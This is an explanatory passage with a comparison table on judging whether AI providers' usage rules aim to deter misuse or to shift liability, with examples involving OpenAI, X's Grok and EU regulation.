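Outsiders rarely know why a company wrote a particular rule, but they can see how it treats the rule afterwards. The best evidence that a rule is meant to do more than shift liability is that the company makes sacrifices for it that would be pointless if it only wanted protection in court.

| What to look at | Suggests an aim to deter | Suggests an aim to protect the provider |
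|---|---|---|
| Where users see the rule | In the product, as they make the request | Only in the terms |
| How the provider words it | It names an act that users would recognise | It is so broad that harmless or vulnerable users break it |
| When the provider first acts on a breach | Soon after detecting it | After a lawsuit or a scandal |
| What the provider publishes | How often people break the rule again after a warning | Nothing, or only totals |
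| Who pays if a safeguard fails | The provider accepts some of the cost | The user, up to the limits of the law |

How soon a provider first acts on a breach it knows about is probably the best evidence of whether its policy is meant to deter misuse or mainly to shift liability. A provider that knew of a breach for months and did nothing until a victim sued almost certainly wasn't using the rule to change that user's behaviour. Publishing figures on repeat offences also suggests that a provider is trying to deter misuse, because a plaintiff could use those figures against it.

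The signs are best applied to one rule at a time, since the same provider can have some rules that deter misuse and others that mainly shift liability. OpenAI's rule against sexual material involving children looks like a real attempt at deterrence, because the company says it closes the account at once and reports the user. Its rule against using ChatGPT for suicide looks much more like protection from liability when its lawyers cite it against the parents of a 16-year-old. X's threat over Grok named a penalty and appeared while the misuse was happening, but it fails the test because X left the tool that made the pictures unchanged.

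Licences for downloadable models are harder to classify, because even a developer that sincerely intends to enforce its licence can't act soon after a breach it can't see.

Under the EU's new rule, even a provider that cares only about its own liability needs safeguards that demonstrably work. Effective filters will therefore be weaker evidence of a company's motives in Europe than elsewhere, though they will benefit the people in the pictures whatever those motives are.
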